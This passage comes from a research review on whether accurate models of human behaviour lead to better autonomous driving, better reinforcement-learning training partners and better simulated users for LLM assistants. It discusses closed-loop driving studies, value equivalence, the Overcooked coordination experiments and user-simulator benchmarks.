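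Human judges are another option. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, used them to assess planned paths rather than forecasts. Annotators judged whether a planner's path added a threat compared with an expert driver's. Across 151 difficult scenes, the planner closest to the expert, with an average displacement error (ADE) of 2.44 metres, had the fewest threat-free paths (35%), while the furthest, at 2.62 metres, had the most (49%). Within each planner's results, however, larger displacements did go with more threats. The labels need skilled annotators, since people outside the research team agreed with each other less.

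### Whether the new scores track driving

Few of these metrics come with evidence that they predict how well a car drives. *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) looked for such evidence in 9,059 nuScenes scenarios, using one planner and three learned forecasters. The car tended to drive worse in scenarios with lower ADE, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.40 depending on the forecaster. These figures compare scenarios, so they don't show that switching to a more accurate forecaster would make a car drive worse. Slow traffic could explain part of the pattern, because vehicles that barely move are easy to forecast and also delay the car.

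Their alternative, ED-Eva, rewards varied forecasts in dangerous scenes and accurate ones in simple scenes:

Score = P × spread − (1 − P) × ADE

P is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and spread measures the area the predicted paths cover. ED-Eva's correlation with driving performance was positive for all three forecasters, but at 0.18 to 0.27 it accounts for just 3% to 7% of the variation in performance. Spread alone correlated at about 0.6 for one forecaster and −0.6 for the other two. Implausible guesses also score well on spread as long as they are far apart, although Da and colleagues suggest counting only places a vehicle could reach.

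Most of the other metrics share the deeper limitation of open-loop evaluation, that nobody in a recording can react to the car. Philion and colleagues state openly that they assume other road users won't react. They defend this assumption for short periods, and their planner looks only about four seconds ahead. Nakamura and colleagues' simulated drivers did react to the car during the original runs, but the regret calculation then holds their behaviour fixed. If another driver braked because the car edged forward, the calculation assumes that driver would also have braked had the car stayed back.

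The limitation may matter less for ranking whole planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a planning-based score from non-reactive tests ranked eight driving systems much as an interactive simulator did, with a rank correlation of 0.90, though some systems ranked differently in the two.

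## Driving tests in which the forecast changes the car's behaviour

Closed-loop tests can show whether the forecasters with the lowest error on recordings also produce the best driving. Researchers connect each forecaster to a planner, let the planner drive a simulated car, and score the driving.

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasters in this way. The simplest assumes everyone keeps moving at a constant velocity. The most elaborate are neural networks, such as HiVT and LaneGCN, that take in the map and the surrounding traffic. The study paired each forecaster with two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO treats the forecast as certain and picks a speed that avoids collisions over a short period. DESPOT searches many possible futures, allowing for uncertainty and for other people's reactions to the car.

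The simulator, SUMMIT, has real street maps and crowded traffic that responds to the car. In each experiment, the car drove 50 scenarios with each forecaster, following 50-metre paths while the planner controlled only its speed. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness, each rescaled from 0 to 1. DESPOT rarely caused collisions, so Tran and colleagues measured safety by how often the car came within a metre of someone.

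The forecasters were trained on recordings from the same simulator used for the driving tests, so differences between real and simulated people cannot explain any mismatch between accuracy on the recordings and driving performance.

Forecasters' accuracy on the recordings was a poor predictor of how well the car drove. With RVO, average displacement error had no correlation with the driving score. With DESPOT, the car tended to drive better when the forecaster had larger errors, although this could be chance. Scoring only the closest of several guesses gave a stronger link between low error and good driving with RVO, but with DESPOT larger errors still tended to accompany better driving. When Tran and colleagues measured each forecaster's error during the simulated drives, lower error was associated with better driving under both planners.

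### The dynamics gap

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to what they call the dynamics gap. Different forecasts make the car behave differently, and other road users respond, so each forecaster has to predict different traffic. Suppose a forecast leads the car to edge forward at a junction where the recorded driver waited. The cross traffic may slow down, and the forecaster must then predict how drivers react to a move that isn't in the recording.

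Tran and colleagues estimate that the gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. They replaced error on recordings with error during driving, then divided the resulting change in the correlation by the total disparity (0.77 out of 1.00 for RVO and 1.16 out of 1.65 for DESPOT). If the totals measure the distance from a perfect correlation of −1, the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight forecasters, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so the link with DESPOT is only suggestive, and Tran and colleagues call it unsatisfactory.

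The percentages are also not shares of a whole. The same method gives the use of several guesses an effect of 0.70 for RVO, and the effects of all four factors that Tran and colleagues compared add up to 1.42 rather than 1.00. The errors and the driving scores also come from the same drives. Start and end points were random, so a forecaster tested on more crowded streets by chance might have had both larger errors and worse scores, even if nobody had reacted to the car. Repeating the same scenarios with traffic that ignores the car would help separate the effect of crowding from the effect of people reacting to the car.

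Even if the estimate is right, developers can't use forecast error during driving to avoid running a driving test. They have to run the test to measure that error, and the same test gives them the driving score.

### The cost of a slow forecast

An accuracy score doesn't measure how long a forecast takes to compute. This matters for the DESPOT planner, which uses many forecasts while it searches for a plan. Tran and colleagues varied the time available by slowing the simulator down. At 30 Hz the simulator ran in real time, at 3 Hz the planner had ten times as long, and at 1 Hz thirty times as long.

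| Forecaster | Time per forecast (seconds) | Score in real time (30 Hz) | Ten times as long (3 Hz) | Thirty times as long (1 Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| LSTM (a simple neural network) | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies similar past paths) | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

In real time, constant velocity beat HiVT by 0.137. It led by only 0.008 when there was thirty times as long to plan, so nearly all of HiVT's disadvantage came from delay. All eight forecasters did worse in real time than at the slowest setting, and the slower ones generally lost more, which makes the effect of delay more convincing than a single comparison would. However, HiVT did not overtake constant velocity even with the extra time, so its use of the map and the surrounding traffic brought no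 visible benefit in these tests.

The penalty for a slow forecast depends on the computer and the planner. A faster chip would reduce it, and RVO avoids most of it by requesting only one forecast per step.

### A smaller model and a better planner

*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested newer forecasters in nuPlan, a simulator built from over 1,300 hours of real driving. It used 50 15-second scenes in which the car and another road user would reach the same spot at nearly the same time. The other road users repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did.

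One of the two planners uses only the most probable path for each road user. The other, a contingency planner, prepares separate plans for different possible paths. These plans all begin with the same few moves, so the car can delay choosing between them until it is clearer what the other road users will do.

Bouzidi and colleagues also built smaller versions of three neural forecasters. One of these, a smaller MTR, has 86% fewer parameters than the original. For comparison, they included simple rules of motion and an "oracle" that gives the planner everyone's true future path. In nuPlan, a scene scores 0 if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, and up to 1 otherwise.

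| Forecaster | Error of best guess on recordings (metres) | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner | Scenes with a collision, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR, small | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer, small | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 | 2 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 4 |
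| Autobot, small | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Simple rules of motion | 2.23 or more | 0.697 | 0.748 | 2 |

With the contingency planner, the small version of MTR scored 0.850 and the full version 0.818. The small version collided in one scene (2%) and the full version in four (8%). If the two were equally safe, five collisions would split at least this unevenly by chance about three times in eight. These collisions also account for the small version's whole lead. If every collision scored 0, the full version averaged 0.89 in its other scenes and the small version 0.87.

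The other results are no stronger evidence for small models. With the contingency planner, the three small versions had 5 collisions in total and the full versions had 11. With the single-path planner, each group had 20.

The full MTR was also not clearly the more accurate model in this setting. It led by 4 centimetres on new recordings from the datasets used for training. On nuPlan's recordings, which Bouzidi and colleagues kept out of training, both versions had an error of 0.64 metres. In the 50 test scenes, the errors were 0.94 and 0.98 metres. The result is therefore better evidence that the extra parameters didn't help than that greater accuracy did harm.

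Accuracy still mattered, as the contingency planner scored highest with perfect foresight and lowest with the simple rules of motion. Between these extremes, Bouzidi and colleagues found that driving remained good until the forecast error during the simulation reached about 1.3 metres. Less than 15 centimetres separate the top 100 entries on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, so further gains there may not affect driving.

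The choice of planner mattered more than the choice among neural forecasters. Switching to the contingency planner raised every neural forecaster's score by at least 0.12, while the best and worst differed by only 0.06 under that planner. The single-path planner collided in six scenes even with perfect foresight, so better forecasting could not have prevented those collisions.

The dynamics gap cannot explain why forecast accuracy did not correspond to driving performance here, because the other road users moved in the same way whichever forecaster the car used. The car did reach positions that the recorded driver never reached, and the forecasters had to predict from those positions. But Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to how each planner uses its forecasts.

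### Whether forecasts need to be steady

The two studies disagree about temporal consistency, which is how little a forecast changes from one moment to the next. Tran and colleagues found that it was only weakly related to how well the car drove with either of their planners. Bouzidi and colleagues found that it mattered for the single-path planner, with which the two Autobot models, whose forecasts were by far the least steady, had the worst scores. If the most probable path keeps switching between the other car yielding and not yielding, the planner has to keep starting again, and the drive becomes jerky.

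Differences between the planners could explain why these findings disagree. RVO looks only a short way ahead, where successive forecasts probably differ little, and DESPOT considers many futures at once, so neither relies on one long predicted path. The contingency planner doesn't either, and Bouzidi and colleagues found it less sensitive to unsteady forecasts. Steady forecasts may therefore be necessary for some planners but not better in general. But the evidence that steadiness matters comes largely from the Autobot models, which were also poor at estimating which path was most likely, so unsteadiness may not be what hurt their driving.

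Da and colleagues found that driving was worse overall where forecasts were more accurate, because it was slower and less comfortable. Forecast accuracy had almost no correlation with collisions.

### Planners that imitate human drivers

Many newer systems don't separately forecast what other road users will do. A neural network predicts the path a human driver would take, and the car follows it. The network is therefore a model of the driver, and developers often score it by how far its predicted path is from the path a human driver was recorded taking.

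Results from the nuPlan benchmark were an early sign that this score can mislead. In *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), a simple rule for following the car ahead scored only 0.30 when judged against recorded human driving. When it drove the car, it scored 0.73 in replayed traffic and 0.76 in traffic that reacted. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares seven newer systems and finds a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the human path and driving score. Systems with lower error tended to drive slightly better, but a correlation this weak among seven systems could easily be chance. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score.

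In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) tested VaVAM, a planner that imitates human drivers, in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. Plans from drives that ended in a collision were closer to the human path than plans from completed drives, with a median distance of 1.2 metres compared with 2.0 metres. Part of this difference may arise because a collision ends the drive before the car has time to drift far from the recorded route.

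Their main experiment avoids this problem by changing the plans. VaVAM predicts a series of points for the car to pass through, and 44% of these points required the car to turn, accelerate or brake beyond set limits. Zhang and colleagues kept each plan's end point and smoothed the points before it. In 34 scenes, this moved the plans 3 centimetres closer to the human path on average, but it raised the driving score from 23.1 to 39.6 out of 100. For UniAD, smoothing moved the plans 3 centimetres further from the human path and raised the score from 27.8 to 37.3. Displacement error measures each point separately, so it barely reflects whether a car could drive smoothly from one to the next.

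Better comfort accounts for some of this gain. On the full set of 185 test scenes, VaVAM's comfort score rose from 14 to 97, while its score for avoiding collisions rose only from 52 to 54. For three of the four other planners tested, the collision score fell slightly. There is stronger evidence that smoothing improves safety in AlpaSim, a second simulator whose score does not include comfort. In 441 AlpaSim scenes, smoothing cut the share of drives with an at-fault collision from 18.0% to 15.2% for VaVAM, and from 9.3% to 5.5% for another planner, DiffusionDrive.

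A model can also become safer without getting any closer to the human path. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained one version of a network only on recordings and another on simulated drives as well, so that the second learned to recover from its own mistakes. On nuScenes recordings, with a new plan every second, the two versions were equally far from the human path, but the first collided in 2.74% of drives and the second in 2.00%. At a busy intersection in Frankfurt, the collision rates were 10.1% and 2.1%.

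The version trained only on recordings got worse when it replanned very often. At the intersection, its collision rate rose from 1.4% with a single six-second plan to 14.0% with a new plan every half second. Each new plan started from a position that earlier errors had affected, and recordings of good drivers contain few examples of how to recover. Yadav and Meisen repeated their nuScenes tests seven times, and the differences at high replanning rates were much larger than the variation between runs.

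The best evidence for judging models by accuracy comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) examines a family of models that differ mainly in size and amount of training. As the developers used more computing power, the models' forecasts became more accurate and their simulated drives failed less often. Waymo argues that earlier studies found no such link because they compared models with different designs and training objectives. This objection is reasonable, and it suggests that accuracy can be a useful guide for a developer who is scaling up one design. However, Waymo counted a drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Two of these three criteria measure similarity to the human driver, so part of the link between accuracy and fewer failures comes from how Waymo defined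 failure.

Accurate forecasts may matter most just before a collision. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read predictions about other vehicles from the internal activity of driving networks. In near-collisions, information about the dangerous vehicle often appeared too late. When the researchers altered the activity to correct a wrong prediction, the network's plan usually became safer. They also read these plans from the network and did not have the car drive them, so the experiment shows that the predictions influence the plan but not how many collisions a correction would prevent.

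### What small simulated samples can establish

Fifty scenes are enough to reveal a large problem, such as a planner that collides in 12% of them even with perfect foresight, but far too few to compare good systems. A forecaster with no collisions in 50 scenes could still have a true collision rate of almost 6%. A researcher would need about 200 scenes per forecaster for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between collision rates of 2% and 8%, and about 12,000 for rates of 0.2% and 0.4%. Testing both forecasters on the same scenes, as Bouzidi and colleagues did, can reduce the number of scenes needed.

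Comparing only a few systems has a similar weakness. With eight forecasters, a researcher would fail to detect a true correlation of −0.5 about three times in four, so finding no significant link does not show that accuracy is irrelevant. Scores also vary between runs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* puts the variation for one system in the CARLA simulator at about 5 points out of 100, and most published scores come from a single run.

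A combined score can also hide a real difference between planners. In *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of roadworks scenes, two planners' driving scores differed by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. One drove more aggressively and got further along its route, while the other broke fewer rules. Someone who cares mainly about safety would not consider them equal.

Adding more scenes would not correct for unrealistic traffic. Many tests control the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts each car's speed to the vehicle ahead. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces it with learned traffic, in which the simulated cars are trained on human driving and can also change lanes or steer around an obstacle. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) notes that planners trained on data look comparatively better in this traffic.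 It also describes work by Hagedorn and colleagues (2025), who found that the formula made planners look better than learned traffic did, and that the size of this effect varied enough between planners to change their ranking.

Some simulated drivers also yield too readily. Sun and colleagues warn that if the other cars always yield, a planner can accelerate when it should give way and still avoid every simulated collision. Real drivers would not always make room, so a forecaster that predicts they will could do well in the simulator but cause collisions on the road.

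## Simulated people as training partners

Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, can take tens of thousands of attempts, far too many to make with real people. Developers therefore use a human model to play the other driver, the person handing over a tool or the user of a chatbot. This is risky because a car that practises among simulated drivers who always make room will learn to expect it. When a planner uses a poor human model for forecasts, it makes poor choices on the road. In training, a poor model does harm earlier, because it determines which situations the system practises. The system then applies the policy it has learned, a rule for picking an action in each situation, to people who may behave quite differently from the model.

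### Which errors a model can afford

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) coined the term "objective mismatch" for training a model for one objective and using it for another. They studied controllers that learn a model of how a machine responds to commands and then plan with it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, and compared each model's likelihood (the probability it gave to recorded movements) with the reward its controller earned. Higher likelihood on recordings of expert control tended to go with higher reward, but there was no clear trend on data covering the full range of situations.

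They also took a good model of the cart and searched for small changes to it that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. Changing only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, cut the reward from 176 to 98 and slightly improved the likelihood. This shows that a high likelihood cannot rule out a bad model, although ordinary training does not search for such changes.

As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to data near the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best path in advance. Controllers also did worse when the data lay too close to that path, because the model had not learned what happens when the cart strays from it. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) review the many remedies proposed since in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

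Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely which errors are harmless. The value of a situation is the total future reward that a system can expect from it. Many planning methods calculate values by repeating one step, the Bellman update:

New value of a situation = expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next situation

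Here γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if this update gives the same result with both models for every policy and value function in the set. A model that is value equivalent to the real world can still be wrong about anything that doesn't change the results of these updates.

Suppose a robot offers someone a cup. The person takes it with the left hand 30% of the time and with the right hand 60% of the time, and misses it 10% of the time. A successful handover is worth 10 and a miss is worth 0, so the offer has an expected value of 9. One model predicts 85% left, 5% right and 10% misses. It is badly wrong about which hand the person uses, but it still gives the correct value of 9. A second model predicts 30% left, 50% right and 20% misses. It has a much better likelihood, but it gives a value of 8.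 If putting the cup on a table is worth 8.5, the second model leads the robot to use the table and lose 0.5 on average.

Grimm and colleagues prove that training for likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model in this way even when one is available. They also prove that the set of equivalent models shrinks as more policies and value functions are included, until only a perfect model remains. In the example, suppose the cup's handle points the wrong way for left-handed people, so that a left-handed catch is worth only 6. Offering the cup is now worth 7.8, but the first model gives 5.6. Only the true probabilities give the right answer under both sets of values.

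### Realistic drivers and useful drivers

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the most realistic human models are also the best training partners. They built eight driver models using recordings from German motorways. Three combine a rule for changing lanes with a standard formula for following the car ahead (Gipps, Krauß or the Intelligent Driver Model, IDM). Three are neural networks that imitate the recorded drivers, and two accelerate and steer at random. For a second task, they built six models of a person handing over an object. Three don't respond to the receiver's movements, and the other three are neural networks that do.

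They trained a policy with each model, in three separate runs, and tested it with every type of model in the same task, fitted to recordings they had kept out of training. A model's usefulness is the average reward that its policy earned across all these tests. They then asked how much usefulness a developer would lose by choosing the model that looked most realistic:

Normalised regret = (usefulness of the best model − usefulness of the chosen model) / (usefulness of the best model − usefulness of the worst model)

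A score of 0 means that the partner rated most realistic was the best one for training, and a score of 1 means that it was the worst.

Some of the measures use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare features such as speed and acceleration in simulated and recorded behaviour. Others first compress each path into a few numbers, with either a standard statistical method (PCA) or a neural network called an autoencoder. The Fréchet distance then compares the average and spread of the simulated and recorded paths, and density measures how closely the simulated paths cluster around recorded ones.

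| Realism measure | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence averaged over features | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Divergence in speed | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Divergence in acceleration | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, autoencoder | 0.00 to 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance, PCA | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density, autoencoder | 0.01 to 0.61 | 0.00 to 0.02 |
| Density, PCA | 0.01 to 0.85 | 0.07 |

Selecting by averaged divergence gave the best partner for driving and the worst for handovers. The ranges show how results varied when Jiang and colleagues changed only the settings of the compression method. When they selected a driving partner by Fréchet distance, changing the size of the autoencoder could change the selection from the best partner to one of the worst.

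The averaged divergence selected a neural network driver model that had a crash rate of 63% and drove off the road 75% of the time. Its speeds and distances matched the recordings well, and it produced the best policy, but few people would call it realistic. In the handover task, the same measure selected a model that produced the worst policy, even though its movements looked human to Jiang and colleagues.

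They compare each measure with "random" selection, but their baseline is the average regret of all the measures, not of all the models. If every measure picked the worst model, this baseline would be 1.00 and none of them would look worse than random. The regrets in the handover task imply that choosing a model at random would give an average regret between 0.29 and 0.46. The average over all the measures and settings was about 0.52, so a random choice would have worked better than trusting a typical measure. However, many of the measures are variants of one another, and each was tested on only two tasks.

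The definition of usefulness is a bigger concern. Five of the eight driver types in the tests were random drivers or crash-prone neural networks, with crash rates of about 45% or more. A policy that had practised with reckless drivers therefore had an advantage that it might not have on a real motorway. No live person took part in either task.

One result avoids this problem because all the test drivers followed the same model, the IDM. The policy trained with IDM drivers earned an average reward of 26.9 in this test, and policies trained with five other models (Gipps, Krauß and the three neural networks) all earned more. With unlimited training, this would be very unlikely, because training with IDM drivers should then produce the best possible policy for driving among them. The other models must have made learning easier or quicker. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with difficult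 drivers helps a policy cope with trouble, provided the drivers' behaviour has some structure. The two random drivers were even more dangerous, but policies trained with them did badly.

### Cooperation in a cooking game

An experiment with live people provides better evidence for accuracy. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two players share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. Many game-playing systems learn through self-play, practising with copies of themselves. This works in competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help, but in a cooperative game the mistake hurts both players. In one small example from the paper, a system plays as if its partner will make the best move, which would earn the pair 8, but the partner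 makes a different move and they earn 1.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between two people in each of five kitchens. They trained a simple network to imitate the players in half of these games, then trained an agent to cook with that network. Sixty people played with this agent or with one of two agents trained only with other AI agents. The agent trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two, and its overall advantage was statistically significant.

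The self-play agents had learned habits that people didn't share. In one kitchen they used only the top pot and waited there while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another they expected everyone to walk round the counter in the same direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

The imitation network also predicted the participants' moves much better than the self-play agents did, so here the more accurate human model produced the better partner. The agent trained with it had less of an advantage in the two kitchens where the imitation was poor. In simulation, Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with a second imitation network, trained on the other half of the recordings. An agent trained with this second network did best, unlike the policy trained with IDM drivers. Accuracy may matter more in the kitchen because the players must adapt to each other's plans,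 whereas a car on a motorway mostly has to avoid collisions.

A good imitation can still cause failures if the decision rule relies on it too heavily. Carroll and colleagues also built a planner that calculated a near-perfect response to the first imitation network. When they paired the planner with the second network, it got stuck in loops, even though both networks imitated the same group of players.

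They considered whether their main result arose because the imitation network behaved more randomly than a self-play agent and so prepared its partner for a wider range of situations. They thought this unlikely because training with a varied population of AI partners had not solved the problem. Later work gives the idea some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), an agent called CoMeDi learned several deliberately different ways of playing. In one kitchen, with 25 participants, it was the only agent to score higher than an expert human partner.

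But simulated partners also have to vary in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had trained with a population of partners but still kept adding onions when a player wanted to make tomato soup, which made the soup worthless.

### A wrong model that suited its planner

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) compares two ways for a robot car to model another driver. The structured model, called a theory of mind, assumes the driver has goals, such as making progress and avoiding collisions, and learns how much each one matters. The flexible model is a neural network that learns the driver's responses from data without assuming any goals. In the test scenario, trucks blocked the robot's lane, and its best plan was to merge ahead of the other car, whose driver would slow down to make space.

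With the structured model, the robot merged ahead from the start because the model assumed drivers avoid collisions. The flexible model had first learned from a driver alone on the road, so it did not predict that the driver would yield. The robot therefore waited and never collected the data that would have corrected the model. The flexible model improved only when Swamy and colleagues supplied examples of the best plan, and it needed about ten times as much data as the structured model.

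They then changed the simulated driver to violate the structured model's assumptions, for example by adding blind spots or making the driver aggressive. The structured model still did at least as well as the flexible one, but not because its predictions were better. It overestimated how much an aggressive driver, who wanted to stay in front, would slow down. The robot's planner looked only a few steps ahead and would have waited if the forecast had been accurate. Because of the error, the robot merged, which earned a higher reward over the whole drive.

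The two errors cancelled out, so a planner that looked further ahead might have done better with the accurate model. The result also depends on the reward function, which gave a high reward for cutting in front of an aggressive driver. A safety engineer might not choose to reward that. Swamy and colleagues add that in an earlier version of the task, where the robot came up behind a driver to make them move over, almost any prediction led to the right plan. All their drivers were simulated, and they expect flexible models to do better in most tasks once there is enough data.

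### Simulated users for AI assistants

AI assistants need practice partners too, since a conversation can take many turns and real users are expensive to recruit. Most developers simulate the user by instructing another language model to play a person with some goal. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini in this role. For each reply the assistant might give, the program simulates the next few turns and scores the result for task success, brevity and engagement. Training on the average score encourages the assistant to ask a question now if doing so will lead to a better document later.

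Wu and colleagues tested the assistant with 201 people writing documents. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with assistants trained in other ways, and people spent 10.4% less time. A simulator with no special training on real users can therefore be good enough to help train an assistant. But the experiment compared whole training methods, so the gain may have come from rewarding the assistant for looking ahead. A more realistic simulator might also have produced a larger gain.

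Role-playing models are not very lifelike. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that models playing users state their requests too clearly, rarely end a conversation and often slip back into acting as the assistant. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in role only 39% of the time when the assistant said it didn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question and asked the user for it. Better assistants were no better at playing users, and were worse on some measures.

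Naous and colleagues therefore trained UserLM-8b on the users' side of about 344,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The model kept to the user's role 94% of the time and was far better at predicting real users' messages in a separate collection of conversations. They then had GPT-4o act as an assistant and attempt 65 mathematics and programming tasks for simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

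They call the lower score a more realistic estimate, which is plausible, but no real users attempted the same tasks. UserLM-8b also gave the assistant somewhat less of the information it needed and often added demands of its own. Real users do both, but the experiment cannot show whether they do so as often as UserLM-8b.

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and gave complete information too early, so the agent succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also rated the service too generously.

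In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent with simulated customers and with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones, so an average over all tasks could hide both errors. Simulated customers were also a worse substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American English than for other groups.

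### Judging simulators by the assistants they train

These studies measure how well simulated users stand in for real ones in a test, but a simulator that is poor for testing might still be good for training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulators and kept everything else the same, including the language models that judged the conversations. Three simulators were role-players, and the fourth was the same underlying model fine-tuned on real users' messages.

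They tested the assistants on WildBench, in which AI judges use checklists to score replies to 1,024 difficult requests from real users. They also had 283 people write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and choose the better reply at each turn. The last two columns of the table give scores out of 100 in conversations with simulated users.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant, real users | Score with the basic role-player | Score with a new fine-tuned simulator |
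|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 55.4% | 50.6% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-player with real opening messages | 59.9% | | 87.6 | 74.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 61.3% | | 87.6 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 68.4% | 58.1% | 88.7 | 82.8 |

Training an assistant with the basic role-player made no detectable difference to real users, while training one with the fine-tuned simulator clearly helped. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the other in 57.3% of direct comparisons. Because only the simulator differed, this is good evidence that a simulator that has learned from real behaviour makes a better training partner, at least for writing tasks.

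A developer who tested both assistants only with the basic role-player would have missed this difference, since they scored 88.5 and 88.7. It appeared when they were tested with a fine-tuned simulator that neither had trained with, built from later conversations with different AI systems. Suh and colleagues suggest such cross-tests as an inexpensive substitute for a trial with people. The assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator also did slightly better with the two improved role-players than the assistants trained with those role-players, similar to the result for IDM drivers.

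Making the simulator larger helped only if it had learned from real users. Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained assistant on WildBench 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of the time. The larger fine-tuned simulators also predicted real users' messages more accurately, so accuracy was a useful guide among simulators of the same design, as it was with Waymo's driving models. Larger simulators that only role-played users brought no significant gain, perhaps because they wrote more fluently without becoming more like real users.

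The benefit varied by task, as value equivalence would predict. On WildBench, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator satisfied 12.9 percentage points more of the checklist in creative writing than the one trained with the basic role-player. The two did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming. The right answer to a mathematics problem is the same however the user behaves, so errors in the simulated user matter less. The trial with people used only writing tasks, so it probably shows a larger benefit than other uses would.

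Another limitation of the trial is that people compared the fine-tuned simulator's assistant only with the one from the most basic role-player. On WildBench, adding personas to the role-player closed about half of the gap between those two assistants. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues got good results from a role-player told to copy the user's style and show typical user behaviour, though they also started from a larger assistant and used a different reward. The source of the reward may matter as much as the simulated user. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) varies both, and compares rewards from an outside judge with rewards from the simulator itself.

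Realism scores for user simulators may be no more reliable than those for simulated drivers. Zhou and colleagues combine six comparisons with real people into an index from 0 to 100. Real people score 92.7 and the best of 31 simulators scores 76.0. UserLM-8b scores only 62.0, well below many role-players, although it learned from real users in much the same way as the best training partner in Suh and colleagues' experiment. UserLM-8b scores far below GPT-4o on sharing information at a natural pace (50.8 compared with 84.4) but above it on reacting to the agent's mistakes (80.0 compared with 72.4).

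The low index may simply reflect the change from open-ended chat to customer service. But the index weights all six comparisons equally, and an assistant may learn more from a user who objects to its mistakes than from one who gives an order number at the right moment.

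## Laboratory studies with people

Unlike simulated people, live participants often behave in ways that designers don't expect. In a laboratory study, researchers can change the model of human behavior that a robot or AI adviser uses and measure the effect on the person as well as on the task.

### A robot that expects caution

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compared two models of how people choose under uncertainty. The noisily rational model, a standard choice in robotics, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(θR), where R is the action's expected reward and θ measures how reliably people pick the best action. The risk-aware model comes from cumulative prospect theory in behavioural economics. It distorts the rewards, counting a gain of R as R^α with α no greater than 1, and also distorts the probabilities.

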